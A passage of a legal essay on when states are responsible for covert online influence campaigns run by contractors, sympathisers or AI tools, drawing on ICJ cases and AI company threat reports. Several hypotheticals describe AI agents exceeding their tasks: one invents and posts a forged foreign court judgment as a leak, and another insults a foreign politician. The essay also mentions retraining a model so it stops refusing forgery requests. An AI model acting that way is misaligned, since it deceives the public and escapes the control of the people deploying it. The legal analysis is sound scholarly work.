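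The court then asked whether the abuses could be American conduct even though the contras were not an American organ. That required the United States to have had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Financing, organising, training and equipping the contras did not prove such control, even together with help in selecting targets and planning, because the contras could have committed the abuses without it. The reasoning depends on a distinction between enabling people to act and deciding what they do. Money and equipment make many acts possible, including some that the state providing them may never have wanted.

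As the International Law Commission explains, the court still held the United States responsible for its own support for the contras, but attributed the contras' acts to it only where it had taken part and given directions. The court also attributed to the United States a series of attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations that Latin American nationals had carried out for pay and on American instructions. These men are a better comparison for a contractor with a specific task than the contras.

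The case even involved propaganda. In 1983 an American government agency gave the contras a manual on psychological warfare. It advised them to "neutralise" local judges and officials for propaganda purposes, after something like a public trial, and to provoke violence at demonstrations to create "martyrs". According to press reports, a low-level contract employee of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote it. A congressional committee found that the CIA had not supervised the work properly and that most of its officials learned of the manual from the news.

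The court treated supplying the manual as conduct of the United States and held that the United States had thereby encouraged breaches of humanitarian law. It did not attribute to the United States any abuses the manual's readers may have committed. By the same reasoning, a government that gives sympathetic bloggers a trolling guide is responsible for giving it to them, but their posts are attributable to the government only if something else links the posts to it.

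### Srebrenica and the Bosnian Serb army

The ICJ returned to both tests in 2007, in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army had massacred thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Yugoslavia had given the Bosnian Serbs money and weapons, and paid the salaries of some of their officers. Bosnia argued that this made the officers organs of the Yugoslav state, for whose conduct Serbia had to answer. The court disagreed, because the Bosnian Serb president had appointed the officers and they answered to his government. Being paid by a foreign state therefore does not by itself make someone an organ of that state.

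Bosnia also argued that the Bosnian Serb army was an organ in fact if not in law. The court accepted the principle, because otherwise states could escape responsibility by acting through groups whose independence was "purely fictitious". But it described such cases as exceptional, and found that this was not one of them. The Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their main military activities without Belgrade's support, but they had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which showed that they had a "qualified, but real, margin of independence".

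Complete dependence is hard to prove, but if the claimant proves it, everything the group does as the state's instrument counts as the state's conduct. The claimant does not need to show that the state ordered the particular operation.

The data-centre company is not an obvious candidate. It had more than one government client, which normally suggests that a company is not merely the instrument of any one of them. But international law treats China as a single state, so a company that earned all its income from provincial contracts would depend financially on China however many provinces it served. It would still need to lack real autonomy, and the report on Facebook counts against this because it suggests that the team studied the platform and developed its own methods. A shell company that a police department set up, staffed with its own recruits and gave daily tasks would be a stronger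 candidate.

State ownership of a contractor would not be enough to attribute its conduct to the state either. The Commission treats companies as separate from the states that own them, unless the separation is a means of fraud or evasion. When Iran's state oil company seized foreign property, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to order it. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state where the state used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result.

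After rejecting complete dependence, the ICJ looked for instructions or effective control over the massacre itself and found neither. The evidence indicated that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had made the decision. Bosnia had argued that genocide consists of many separate acts, so the court should ask whether Serbia controlled the operations as a whole. The court refused to relax the test, saying that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed a special rule.

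Influence campaigns also consist of many small acts, so this part of the judgment could be a serious obstacle. But requiring proof that an official controlled each of 5,000 comments would be absurd. Mačák reads the test as requiring control over the course of action that included the wrongful acts, not over every act. For the data-centre company, that would be the campaign about electricity prices, since all of its work for Chinese clients would be too broad.

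Mačák explains control by quoting the lawyer Stefan Talmon, who wrote that the state must be able to control an operation's beginning, the way it proceeds and its end. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* in which a state secretly contracts a company to put malicious code into a widely used program, oversees the production and ensures that the program reaches the intended targets. An official with the same power over a troll farm would approve its themes, monitor its output and be able to stop it.

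OpenAI found written instructions in a campaign defending Rudnev, the alleged leader of a cult, who was facing a court case in Argentina. They required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the person in Pakistan who ran the accounts to send daily updates. If a ministry had sent these instructions and acted on the updates, a claimant would have most of what the control test requires.

For contractors, an instruction is easier to prove than effective control and does not require the state to supervise the work afterwards. But the state can still argue that the contractor clearly went beyond the instruction. If the state had effective control, the Commission attributes the conduct to it even if the contractor ignored a particular instruction.

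### Overall control

Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb on trial for crimes against civilians. Some of the charges depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international, which in turn depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting for Yugoslavia. In 1999 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal saw no reason why international law should always require a high degree of control. They held that it was enough for a state to have "overall control" of an organised armed group. Besides paying for and equipping the group, the state had to take part in planning and supervising its military operations, but it did not have to order or control the particular operation in which a crime occurred.

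The judges kept a stricter requirement for individuals and for groups without a military structure. They described an organised group as one with a structure, a chain of command, a set of rules and outward symbols of authority. In such a group, control over the leadership tends to carry down to the members.

The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. It pointed out that the tribunal tried individuals and had not needed to decide when a state is responsible. It added that whether a war is international is a different question from whether a state committed a particular act during it, so the two need not have the same test. The court accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying wars. Its main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and that overall control stretched the connection between the conduct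 of a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

Some lawyers would still like to use the overall control test online, where, as Chen and colleagues note, governments can plan their involvement to stay just below effective control. Mačák gives the example of a state that provides hackers with malware and coordinates the choice of targets with them. This would probably amount to overall control but not effective control. A similar case would be a ministry that supplies a troll farm with account-management software and agrees with it every few months on which politicians to target, but leaves it to run the attacks.

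Supporters of a looser test can also point out that the Commission wrote that the required control is "a matter for appreciation in each case", and that the court decided *Nicaragua* before the World Wide Web existed. The Commission's remark is too vague to help them much. The age of the case is a better argument, but it is a reason to change the law.

Mačák worries mainly that a looser test would make it easier to bring unfounded accusations as well as sound ones, and that the unfounded ones could escalate conflicts. States have shown little interest in such a test. Chen and colleagues cite the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland in support of effective control in cyberspace. They think overall control might one day become a special rule for online conduct, but that it is too early to say it has.

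Even if the overall control test applied, it would miss many operations. Hacker collectives rarely resemble an army, and shared ideology may hold them together more than any command. Commercial troll farms do have managers, staff and reporting lines, but they are not armed groups, which are what the ICTY's judges had in mind. Someone who wanted to apply overall control to a troll farm would have to persuade a court to depart from the ICJ's effective control test, which is the current law, and then to extend overall control from armed groups to businesses.

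The European Court of Human Rights has held states responsible for armed groups on a broader basis. In July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, it found Russia responsible for abuses by separatists in eastern Ukraine, having decided in 2023 that from May 2014 Russia had effective control over the areas they held. Under an approach that goes back to *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), a state with that kind of control can be responsible for what the local administration does without controlling its policies in detail. The European Court uses "effective control" here to mean control over territory, whereas the ICJ in *Nicaragua* meant control over an operation. The territorial test is of little use for influence operations like those of a company that posts comments on American websites from China, because the company does not govern any part of America.

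### Acting "on behalf of" the state

Mackenzie-Gray Scott thinks both sides in this debate are arguing about the wrong thing. He regards effective control and overall control as inventions of judges, and says the debate over them has drawn attention away from Ago's 1974 wording. He would first ask whether the contractor was in fact acting on behalf of the state, and then look for indicators of this. These would include instructions, direction and control, but a court could consider others.

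Mackenzie-Gray Scott gives the example of a state that wants to undermine another country's vaccination effort during a pandemic. The state hires a contractor under a secret agreement to spread anti-vaccine messages on social media. Later it orders an official review, which finds that officials did not sufficiently control the contractor. The lack of supervision looks like incompetence, but it protects the state from responsibility. Mackenzie-Gray Scott says the story is not hypothetical and points to the American government contractor General Dynamics Information Technology.

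He is right that a control test gives governments a reason to keep their distance. But his example is less of a problem for Article 8 than he suggests. A state that hires a company to spread anti-vaccine messages has instructed it to do so. Either instructions or control is enough under Article 8, so a review that finds poor control does not help the state if the claimant has the contract. If the contract stays secret, the claimant will also have trouble showing that the company was acting on the state's behalf. The older wording would make more difference where officials hire a contractor for a broad purpose, such as weakening a rival government, and let it decide what to do.

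Even there, the gain is uncertain. Mačák regards Ago's wording as narrower than the present article. In his commentary, Ago required genuine proof that state organs had appointed the people to a particular function or task. Crawford changed the wording to widen the rule, because he thought that express instructions would be very difficult to prove in many unlawful operations. Ago's commentary therefore supports Mačák, although the words "on behalf of" taken alone support Mackenzie-Gray Scott. The ICJ treated the final text of Article 8 as customary law in 2007, so a claimant who relied on the 1974 draft would be asking the court to depart from that position.

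### Contractors, media brands and sympathisers

Some private operators have no client. Rybar is a Russian media brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to it, some of them probably in Russia. The users wrote and translated material for Rybar's channels and also produced batches of comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to the brand. In one case, six of seven tweets from a single prompt appeared on six different accounts. One of those tweets got more than 150,000 views and another got 57.

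The main user also worked on sales material that offered unnamed clients a network of accounts to amplify their messages, an "investigative journalism" website about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. A separate proposal described what seemed to be an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. Another prompt outlined a campaign in Madagascar that included stirring up protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI saw no activity on the ground that matched these proposals.

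A sales pitch goes from the contractor to the client, which is the reverse of an instruction. If a government accepted one, whether Russia's or another, the campaign would become that government's act. OpenAI does not report that the Russian state subsidises Rybar. If Russia did so while Rybar went on choosing its own subjects, only the subsidy would be Russia's conduct, and not Rybar's posts, for the same reason that American money did not turn the contras' abuses into American acts. Rybar's search for other customers would also count against complete dependence. If a Russian official commissioned a series of posts about, say, an election in Moldova, that series alone would become Russia's conduct.

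The acts of unpaid sympathisers are even harder to attribute to a state. Mačák discusses reports that Russian agents used online forums to urge patriotic hackers to attack Estonian networks in 2007. He concludes that even if the reports were true, Russia would be responsible for what its agents did in the forums, not for the hackers' attacks. Shared goals and public encouragement are not enough to make the sympathisers' acts those of the state. The answer is less clear when a state makes a private request to a particular person. If a police unit asks an influencer to post a specific message and the influencer agrees, Chen and colleagues' definition of instructions seems to cover it. For Mačák, it would depend on whether the influencer had really placed themselves under the unit's orders.

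The table assumes that a government office has ordered the contractor to run a particular covert campaign, which is more than OpenAI shows in the data-centre case. It also assumes that the media brand receives a state subsidy but chooses its own subjects, and that the sympathisers respond only to general appeals.

| Test | Tasked contractor | Subsidised media brand | Unpaid sympathisers |
|---|---|---|---|
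| Article 5 | Probably not, since posting comments uses no public power | No, unless the law gives it public powers | No |
| Article 8: instructions | Yes, for the campaign ordered | No, unless an official commissions a particular campaign | No |
| Article 8: direction | Yes, if officials keep guiding the campaign | Only if officials guide the posts in question | No |
| Article 8: effective control | Only if officials can start, shape and stop the campaign | No | No |
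| Complete dependence, under Article 4 | Only if the company has no real autonomy | No, if it really chooses its own subjects | No |
| Overall control, which the ICJ rejects for state responsibility | Probably, if the state helps to plan the work and a court extends the test to companies | No, because money alone is not enough | No |
| "In fact acting on behalf of" the state, from the 1974 draft | Yes | Arguable on Mackenzie-Gray Scott's reading, but not on Mačák's | No |

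## Whether the AI system changes who acted

A government accused over an influence campaign that used AI might argue that the machine, not the state, produced the words. A claimant testing that argument must first identify the conduct it is complaining about, because such a campaign contains several acts and most of them have no effect on another state.

### The request, the output and the post

Suppose an officer asks a chatbot for twenty comments attacking a foreign minister, reads them, and posts eight from fake accounts. Typing the request is part of the officer's job, so it is the state's conduct under Article 4. But the request reaches nobody in the minister's country, so it is only preparation, which international law seldom forbids. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had acted wrongfully by diverting the Danube, but not by building the works for the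 diversion on its own territory.

If an AI system drafts twenty comments and an officer discards twelve and posts the other eight, foreign readers see only those eight. Posting them is therefore the conduct that could breach a duty owed to those readers' state.

Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) reports that the user asked ChatGPT itself to post and spread negative comments, whereas OpenAI describes a request for help with a plan that included posting. The difference is small for a chatbot that only returns text, but it would be larger for an AI agent, which takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The officer's request might then be the last thing any person does before the posts appear. The claimant would still complain about the posts, but would have to trace them to that request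 instead of to an officer who posted them.

### Refusals and edited reports

ChatGPT refused to help plan the Takaichi campaign, but its refusal did not change who published the posts that followed. A ministry's leaflet is still the ministry's if one printer turns it down and another prints it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages, along with websites and social media accounts. If a refusal broke the legal link between a state and a campaign, the state could avoid responsibility for any campaign by getting one model to refuse and then using another.

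The refusal would have mattered more if the user's colleagues had then given up, because there would have been a request but no posts, and the law of state responsibility has no general rule against attempts. The request would still be evidence of what the user wanted.

ChatGPT did help when the user came back with a status report to edit. If the user was an official, editing the report was China's conduct, but it breached no duty owed to Japan, because a better-worded report to a superior in China does nothing to Japan. Any breach would lie in the posts that the report describes, and Japan would have to connect those to China in the usual ways. The AI only did paperwork, and Japan's claim would be the same if the user had written everything by hand.

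### Does the output belong to the user?

The usual argument for treating AI output as the user's is that only the conduct of persons can be attributed to a state, and an AI system is not a legal person.

That conclusion does not follow. The premises show only that the output is not the machine's own conduct, and it might be nobody's, like the damage from a storm. The argument needs a third premise, that using a tool is something a person does and that what the tool does during that use is part of the person's conduct. This premise is hardest to defend for agents that choose their own steps.

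The first premise comes from the International Law Commission's view that there is always some human conduct behind what a state does. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reads this strictly, so that a state cannot be responsible for harm that does not originate in human conduct. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about designing AI agents to obey treaties, reads it more loosely, so that an act must involve *some* human action but could still be mostly the work of a machine. The disagreement hardly matters for an agent that an official has started, because starting it is a human act on either reading.

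The second premise holds for now. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that current law universally treats AI systems as objects. A state could grant them legal personality in its domestic law, as some states have done for ships, temples and idols, but it would still be responsible for a propaganda agent that it runs. Some scholars, including Jaemin Lee and Samuli Haataja, think that an AI system could count as an "organ" or "entity" under the Articles, which would tie the system more closely to the state. Rohit Gupta rejects this reading of the present law in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), arguing that those words refer to the human beings behind the conduct. An agent's freedom to choose its own steps does not make it a legal person either, just as a police dog does not become one by choosing where to bite.

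The third premise is easy to accept for simple tools. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the data-centre team used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. The team's automated logins ran without a person at each step, but it would be odd to say that the team had not logged in.

Boutin doubts that this reasoning always works for more autonomous systems. If operators cannot meaningfully influence the outcome, she argues, there may be no conduct of theirs to attribute. People also tend to accept the recommendations of a system that works too fast for them to check. Her solution is to look for the human decision elsewhere in the organisation. She writes about military systems, but her scenarios can be adapted to a police unit that runs fake accounts:

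- An officer who rewrites every post controls the result, so the claimant can rely on the officer's conduct.
- If an agent posts all night unattended, the claimant can rely on the decision to deploy it and on the limits that somebody set for it.
- If an officer approves 500 drafts an hour, the approval may be a formality. The claimant can then rely on the superiors who adopted the system.
- If a future system were so independent that its behaviour had only a vague link to any human act, attribution through human conduct might fail.

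For a police unit, the first three scenarios lead to the same result because the officer and the superiors are all organs of one state. The position is different if a private company runs the agent for a government client. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) discusses Hamas's use of AI-enabled weapons, which came mainly from Iran, and explains that Article 8 requires the state to control the armed group. Similarly, a claimant would have to show that the government instructed, directed or controlled the company, not the company's software.

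The third premise is weakest when the agent does something unrelated to its task. Suppose a ministry deploys an agent to answer questions about visas, and it starts insulting a foreign politician on social media. The ministry put the agent online, but did not use it to insult anyone. Pacholska (2022) points out in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that no general rule makes states responsible for their inanimate objects, although special regimes cover some, such as space objects. The claimant would therefore have to rely on what officials did or failed to do, such as giving the agent access to a social media account or leaving it running after complaints.

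### Instrument, control or foreseeability

Pacholska treats an AI system as an instrument of the state organ that deploys it. She imagines an automated system guarding a military base that mistakes fleeing villagers with machetes for attackers and fires without human approval. The commander who decided to deploy the system is an organ of the state, so the state is responsible. According to Gupta, Paola Gaeta also bases attribution on the initial deployment, even for fully autonomous systems.

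This is the best account of attribution, but Pacholska's example makes it look easier to apply to influence operations than it is. The laws of war require a commander to take feasible steps to verify a target, so deploying a weapon that cannot do this reliably is itself a breach. A similar duty for a press officer to check posts before an agent publishes them is hard to find. The claimant usually has to complain about the posts, not the deployment, and must then show how the two are connected. Pacholska writes that no causal link needs to be proved. That is correct for attribution, but a rule that forbids causing a particular result still requires proof of causation.

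Pacholska also proposes that future law could treat fully autonomous weapons as "agents" of the state, because it seems unfair for a commander to face military justice when a properly tested weapon malfunctions. She relies on an International Court of Justice definition that includes "any person through whom it acts". She thinks this doesn't exclude objects, though the word "person" is an obvious problem for that reading. But as she says, state responsibility does not generally depend on anybody's state of mind. A state can be responsible even if its officer deserves no punishment, so the unfairness is a weak reason to change the rules on attribution.

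A second position makes attribution depend on effective control. Pacholska cites J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel (2016) for the view that a state is not responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless it has direct and effective control over what the machine does. But courts developed this test for people outside the state who have their own loyalties, such as the contras, and that description does not fit a police department's software. The test would also reward carelessness, because a department that let its AI agent run unsupervised would have a better defence than one that watched it closely.

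*Treaty-Following AI* uses the same test to reach the opposite result. It argues that a state has effective control of its agent because it gives the prompts, supplies the infrastructure and can stop the agent at any moment. It adds that the agent may even be completely dependent on the state, since it cannot run without computing power. But in *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice distinguished having a means of control from using it, and the ability to stop an agent is only a means until the state uses it. With a commercial model, the supplier or its hosts own the computers, so an agent running on ChatGPT would depend on OpenAI at least as much as on the police.

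The third position bases responsibility on causation and foreseeability. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that AI systems are often too opaque for anyone to reconstruct what a state intended. He would hold a state that deploys such a system responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. Boutin goes further in one respect by making a causal link part of attribution itself.

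Gupta calls Boutin's reliance on causality a fundamental error. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, explains most clearly where causation belongs. Attribution comes first and concerns whether the person acted for the state. Causation concerns what that person's act brought about, and it matters at the stage of breach if the rule in question requires a result. Gupta therefore goes too far in treating causality as irrelevant to state responsibility. It can be part of the rule the state broke, and a state owes reparation only for injury its wrongful act caused.

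Marques draws mainly on the ban on the use of force, which depends on effects such as death and physical damage, and applies his conclusions to cyber operations generally. But a rule against coercion may still require proof of what the state intended, even when intent is hard to establish.

Where causation matters, Buchan requires both that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct and that the connection is close enough to justify responsibility. To judge closeness, tribunals have variously asked whether the harm was direct, proximate or foreseeable. Buchan prefers to ask what a reasonable state would have expected, and finds similar language in the positions of Australia, New Zealand and the African Union on the use of force. Under his approach, almost anything an inadequately tested system does may be foreseeable. An outsider's interference might break the chain of causation,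 but only if a reasonable state would not have expected it.

### An agent that forges a court document

Suppose an official in a trade ministry tells an AI agent to post about tariff policy for a week from thirty accounts aimed at another country. The official says nothing about documents. On the third day, the agent writes a fake judgment in which one of that country's courts strikes down a tariff, and posts it as a leak.

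Article 7 does not strictly cover this, because the agent is neither a state organ nor a person or body with governmental authority. Gupta therefore thinks the article can apply only to the human who approved the system's use. Boutin considers applying it to the AI itself, but only if the law came to treat AI as an agent in its own right, which she thinks would be a mistake.

The claimant does not need Article 7 here. The official ran a posting campaign for the ministry and chose a tool that would write and publish without review. The fake judgment is one of the campaign's posts, on the subject the official chose and from accounts the official supplied, so posting it is the ministry's conduct. Article 7 would help if the ministry had forbidden staff to let agents publish unsupervised, because the official would then be in the same position as the sergeant who used a forbidden chatbot for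 the unit's posts.

A ministry that uses an AI agent directly may be in a worse legal position than if it had hired people. A government might reply that it would not necessarily be responsible if a contractor's employees had forged the judgment, since they might clearly have gone beyond their instructions. But employees make their own decisions and can answer for them. If the ministry uses the agent directly, no other person's independent decision could separate the forgery from the ministry. If a contractor ran the agent, the claimant would again have to address whether the forgery was incidental to the ministry's order or clearly went beyond it.

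Even if posting the forged judgment counts as an act of the state, it may not be a breach. Buchan accepts that intention is a critical element of the rule on non-intervention, and quotes another international lawyer, Christian Henderson, who regards "unintentional coercion" as something of a misnomer. That intention has to come from people in the ministry. An AI agent may have produced the judgment because it was an effective way to complete the task, but that does not show the state meant to coerce anyone. If the official only wanted to persuade readers that tariffs are harmful, the forgery alone would not breach a rule that requires an intention to coerce.

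The answer is less clear if the ministry was trying to force the other government to drop the tariff. In discussing the use of force, Buchan distinguishes an intention to hit a specific target from an intention to use force against a particular state. Buchan does not apply this distinction to non-intervention, but it could be extended by analogy. If a general intention to coerce that government were enough, the ministry would meet the requirement even though it had not chosen forgery as the means. If a more specific intention were required, the ministry could say that it never intended the forgery.

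A ministry could reasonably expect some false posts because language models often invent things, but expecting a risk is different from intending the result. However, Buchan notes that a state may intend an effect that it knows is virtually certain to follow. The claimant would therefore have a much better case if the agent had forged documents in each of its last five campaigns and the ministry ran it again without changes. The case would also be much better if the official discovered the judgment on the fourth day and left it online, because a person would then have decided to keep using it. If a rule requires a result but no intention, the ministry's failure to test the agent could be enough.

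### The company that supplies the model

A company like OpenAI does not act on a state's instructions under Article 8 just because an official uses its model. A prompt is an instruction that the company's computers carry out, but the article concerns a person or group that in fact acts for the state. A company that offers the same automated service to hundreds of millions of people has not agreed to run a campaign for one of them, and its staff may not know the campaign exists. OpenAI also forbids such campaigns. The official is using a product, much as someone might use a telephone network to make threats.

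If a ministry hired an AI company to build and run an agent for a particular campaign, the company would be a contractor, and the usual tests for contractors would apply. If the company only supplied a custom model on the ministry's instructions, supplying it might be the state's conduct, but the company would not be the author of the posts, because the ministry's own staff would have published them.

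The supplier is not usually responsible in its own right either. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that private businesses are not liable under international law for the harm they cause, though domestic law may give victims a claim. The supplier's nationality also does not make the posts an act of its home state, whose own duties are a separate matter.

When the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the supplier is even less involved, because it takes no part in the use and cannot stop an agent halfway through a task. If a Russian agency downloaded Qwen and used it to write propaganda, neither Qwen's developer nor China would become the author of the posts merely because the model is Chinese.

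Running the model locally does not change the test for attribution, but it leaves the ministry fewer grounds to deny responsibility. The ministry supplies the computing power and only it can switch the system off, so the argument from control in *Treaty-Following AI* fits this case better than it fits ChatGPT. The ministry can also retrain the model. If its staff retrain it to stop refusing requests to forge official documents, they can hardly claim that they did not expect a forgery.

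## When a state adopts an operation or fails to stop it

Article 8 does not apply when sympathisers run a campaign that no official ordered, guided or controlled. A government can still become responsible for their posts if it later adopts the campaign as its own. It can also be responsible for failing to stop people on its territory from harming another state.

### How a state adopts private conduct

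Under Article 11, conduct that the other rules do not attribute to a state becomes its act "if and to the extent that the State acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The state has to both identify the conduct and accept responsibility for it. The International Law Commission requires this to be clear and unequivocal, whether in words or through behaviour.

The leading example is the Tehran embassy case. On 4 November 1979 militants took about three hours to overrun the American embassy, and no police or soldiers intervened. The ICJ (1980) did not attribute the attack to Iran, because the evidence did not show that any state body had told the militants to carry it out. Ayatollah Khomeini reportedly telephoned his congratulations that evening, but the court held that later praise did not change the attack's unofficial character.

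Iran's position changed over the next two weeks. The foreign minister announced that the government endorsed and supported the students. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former shah for trial and returned his property. Other Iranian authorities complied with this policy. The court held that the authorities' approval and their decision to prolong the occupation made the continuing occupation an act of Iran and the militants its agents.

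Khomeini's decree went well beyond praise. He chose to prolong the occupation of the American embassy and used it to press a demand of Iran's own, whereas he had told militants who seized the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah to leave as soon as possible.

The court did not have to decide whether Iran had also adopted the original attack, because it held Iran responsible for that day on another ground. The Commission sees good reason to backdate an adoption that is unequivocal and unqualified. It cites an arbitration over lighthouses that held Greece responsible for a breach of contract that Crete had begun while it was an autonomous Ottoman territory. Backdating would matter for influence operations because an election is usually over before any government would admit to interfering in it.

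Adoption settles attribution only, and the claimant still has to show a breach.

### Why covert campaigns rarely qualify

According to the Commission, a state does not adopt conduct by acknowledging or approving of it. Chen and colleagues look for explicit adoption at the highest level of government, and add that passively benefiting from the conduct is not enough. So if a government's sympathisers spend months attacking a candidate abroad and the government's favourite wins, the government does not adopt their campaign by being pleased with the result.

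To adopt a network of fake accounts, a government would have to admit that they were fake, which would usually ruin the campaign. A government can benefit politically from praising an operation without adopting it. Mikanagi (2021), in *Application of the Due Diligence Principle to Cyber Operations*, recalls the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which was about to release a film that mocked a fictional North Korean leader. North Korea praised the hackers at length but carefully disavowed any responsibility, so its statement did not adopt the hack. American investigators alleged that the hackers were working for North Korea, but that claim depends on rules other than adoption.

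Ireland's position appears looser than the Commission's but is probably close to it. Ireland says a state can become responsible for an outsider's cyber operation when it "essentially takes ownership of the act", and that "support, approval and/or acquiescence" might show this. If acquiescence were enough by itself, every government that ignored a troll farm would be responsible for its posts, so Ireland more likely means that these are kinds of evidence and that ownership is still the test.

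A state can sometimes adopt conduct without saying so. In 1960 a group of Israelis seized Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires, and Israel put him on trial. Golda Meir, the foreign minister, called his captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that Israel was involved. The Commission thinks this may be a case of adoption, and says adoption can settle doubts about whether people were already acting for the state under Article 8. But Israel held Eichmann and tried him in public, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for anonymous comments. If an embassy reposts such a comment, the repost is the state's own conduct under Article 4, but the original account and its other posts still count as private conduct.

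### The argument for relying more on Article 11

Mackenzie-Gray Scott would like Article 11 to be used more for outsourced information operations. On his reading, the court in the Tehran case considered the cumulative effect of what Iran did. Public support alone does not amount to adoption, but it might if the state also helps the wrongdoing continue.

This is a fair reading of the judgment, and it could apply to a campaign that a government openly backs. Suppose a platform closes the undeclared accounts that post comments for Rybar. A Russian minister then names the accounts on television, calls their work patriotic, says Russia will keep it going, and has the ministry supply new phone numbers and servers. That is close to what Iran did. But Russia would have adopted only the conduct the minister acknowledged, not, for example, Rybar's sales pitches in Africa.

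Without the television appearance, the ministry has only supplied servers. That is the ministry's own conduct, but under *Nicaragua* it does not make the posts Russia's. Chen and colleagues mention a suggestion from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* that a state might adopt a private operation by using its cyber capabilities to shield the operation from attempts to stop it. This would be useful in cases of secret help, but it is difficult to reconcile with their requirement of explicit adoption at the highest level, because secretly moving an operation to a safer server is not explicit adoption.

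Mackenzie-Gray Scott's argument is therefore least useful against the operations that worry him most, because a government that hires a contractor to hide its own role is unlikely to praise the contractor in public. He seems to accept this, since he calls legal accountability for information operations "intractable at best" and sees more value in Article 11 as a moral ideal. The Commission allows a state to accept responsibility for conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regretted. A new government might do this for something its predecessor's supporters had done, but the rule does not help when a government denies everything.

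### Responsibility for an omission

The ICJ also held Iran responsible for 4 November because Iran had failed to protect the embassy. The authorities knew of their duty, knew from the embassy's calls for help that it was under attack, had the means to respond, and did nothing. By contrast, when armed men took the same embassy in February 1979, the government sent Revolutionary Guards, who quickly freed the ambassador and his staff.

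Iran's duty came mainly from treaties that protect diplomats, which do not cover a foreign public's social media feeds. A more general duty comes from the Corfu Channel case, which concerned naval mines. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed 45 people and wounded 42, according to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016). Albania had no navy, and Britain argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance.

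In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the ICJ found that Britain had not proved who laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and warned nobody, although a lookout post had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion. The court relied on every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

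In *Corfu Channel*, the Albanian authorities did wrong by failing to warn ships about the mines. The authorities were organs of Albania, so their omission was Albania's conduct, and nobody had to connect Albania to whoever laid the mines. Lawyers usually discuss the duty Albania breached as due diligence, which requires a state to take feasible steps against harm to other states when it knows the harm is coming from its territory.

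### What the duty requires

A claimant has to show that the state knew, or at least should have known, what was happening. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ refused to presume this just because the mines were in Albanian waters. It relied instead on evidence that Albania watched the channel closely and could hardly have missed the minelaying. The court's experts took a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers on shore saw and heard it. Lookouts cannot detect a troll farm this way, so outside warnings matter more online. But the court also said that a state asked for an explanation cannot simply plead ignorance, and may have to say what inquiries it has made.

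The activity must also violate another state's rights. This requirement is hard to apply when the operators are private, because the rule on non-intervention binds only states. The sensible test is whether the campaign would have violated the target's rights if the state had run it.

Mikanagi, a senior lawyer at Japan's foreign ministry who was writing for himself, quotes Japan's official position of 2021, which concerns operations with "serious adverse consequences", such as damage to critical infrastructure. Deleting a voter register might well be serious enough, but most trolling would not be, unless the duty covers much less serious harm than in the examples states and lawyers usually give.

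Finally, the state must have failed to do something it could reasonably have done. Mikanagi takes two ideas from older cases. The 1872 *Alabama* award required neutral governments in wartime to take care in proportion to the risk. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ held that Belgrade had to use its influence over the Bosnian Serb army to try to prevent genocide, and did not believe its claim that it had been powerless. That duty came from the Genocide Convention, so the case is only an analogy for cyber operations. Japan draws on the same idea in its position that a state that finances or otherwise supports a group is presumed to have a duty to use its influence to prevent a seriously harmful operation if another state credibly warns it that the group may be involved.

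Evidence that fails the control test can still help a claimant show a breach of due diligence. For example, a government's unused power to cut off a group's money does not prove that it controls the group. But if the government could stop the group by threatening its funding, it may be in breach of due diligence because it does not try.

Mikanagi concedes that nobody has settled how closely states must monitor activity on their territory, or how credible a warning has to be. He recommends a duty to use existing influence partly because it would not give governments an excuse for intrusive measures that restrict free expression. The risk of such restrictions is greater for influence operations than for hacking, because the state would be stopping speech.

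### Whether the duty binds states online

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a set of voluntary norms, including that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts through information technology. The UK argues that because states have called this norm non-binding, there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists Israel, New Zealand and Canada as also treating the norm as voluntary.

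CCDCOE regards the duty as binding. An earlier version of the page lists Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and the Netherlands as sharing that view. In that version, CCDCOE described the duty as one to make an effort, not to guarantee a result.

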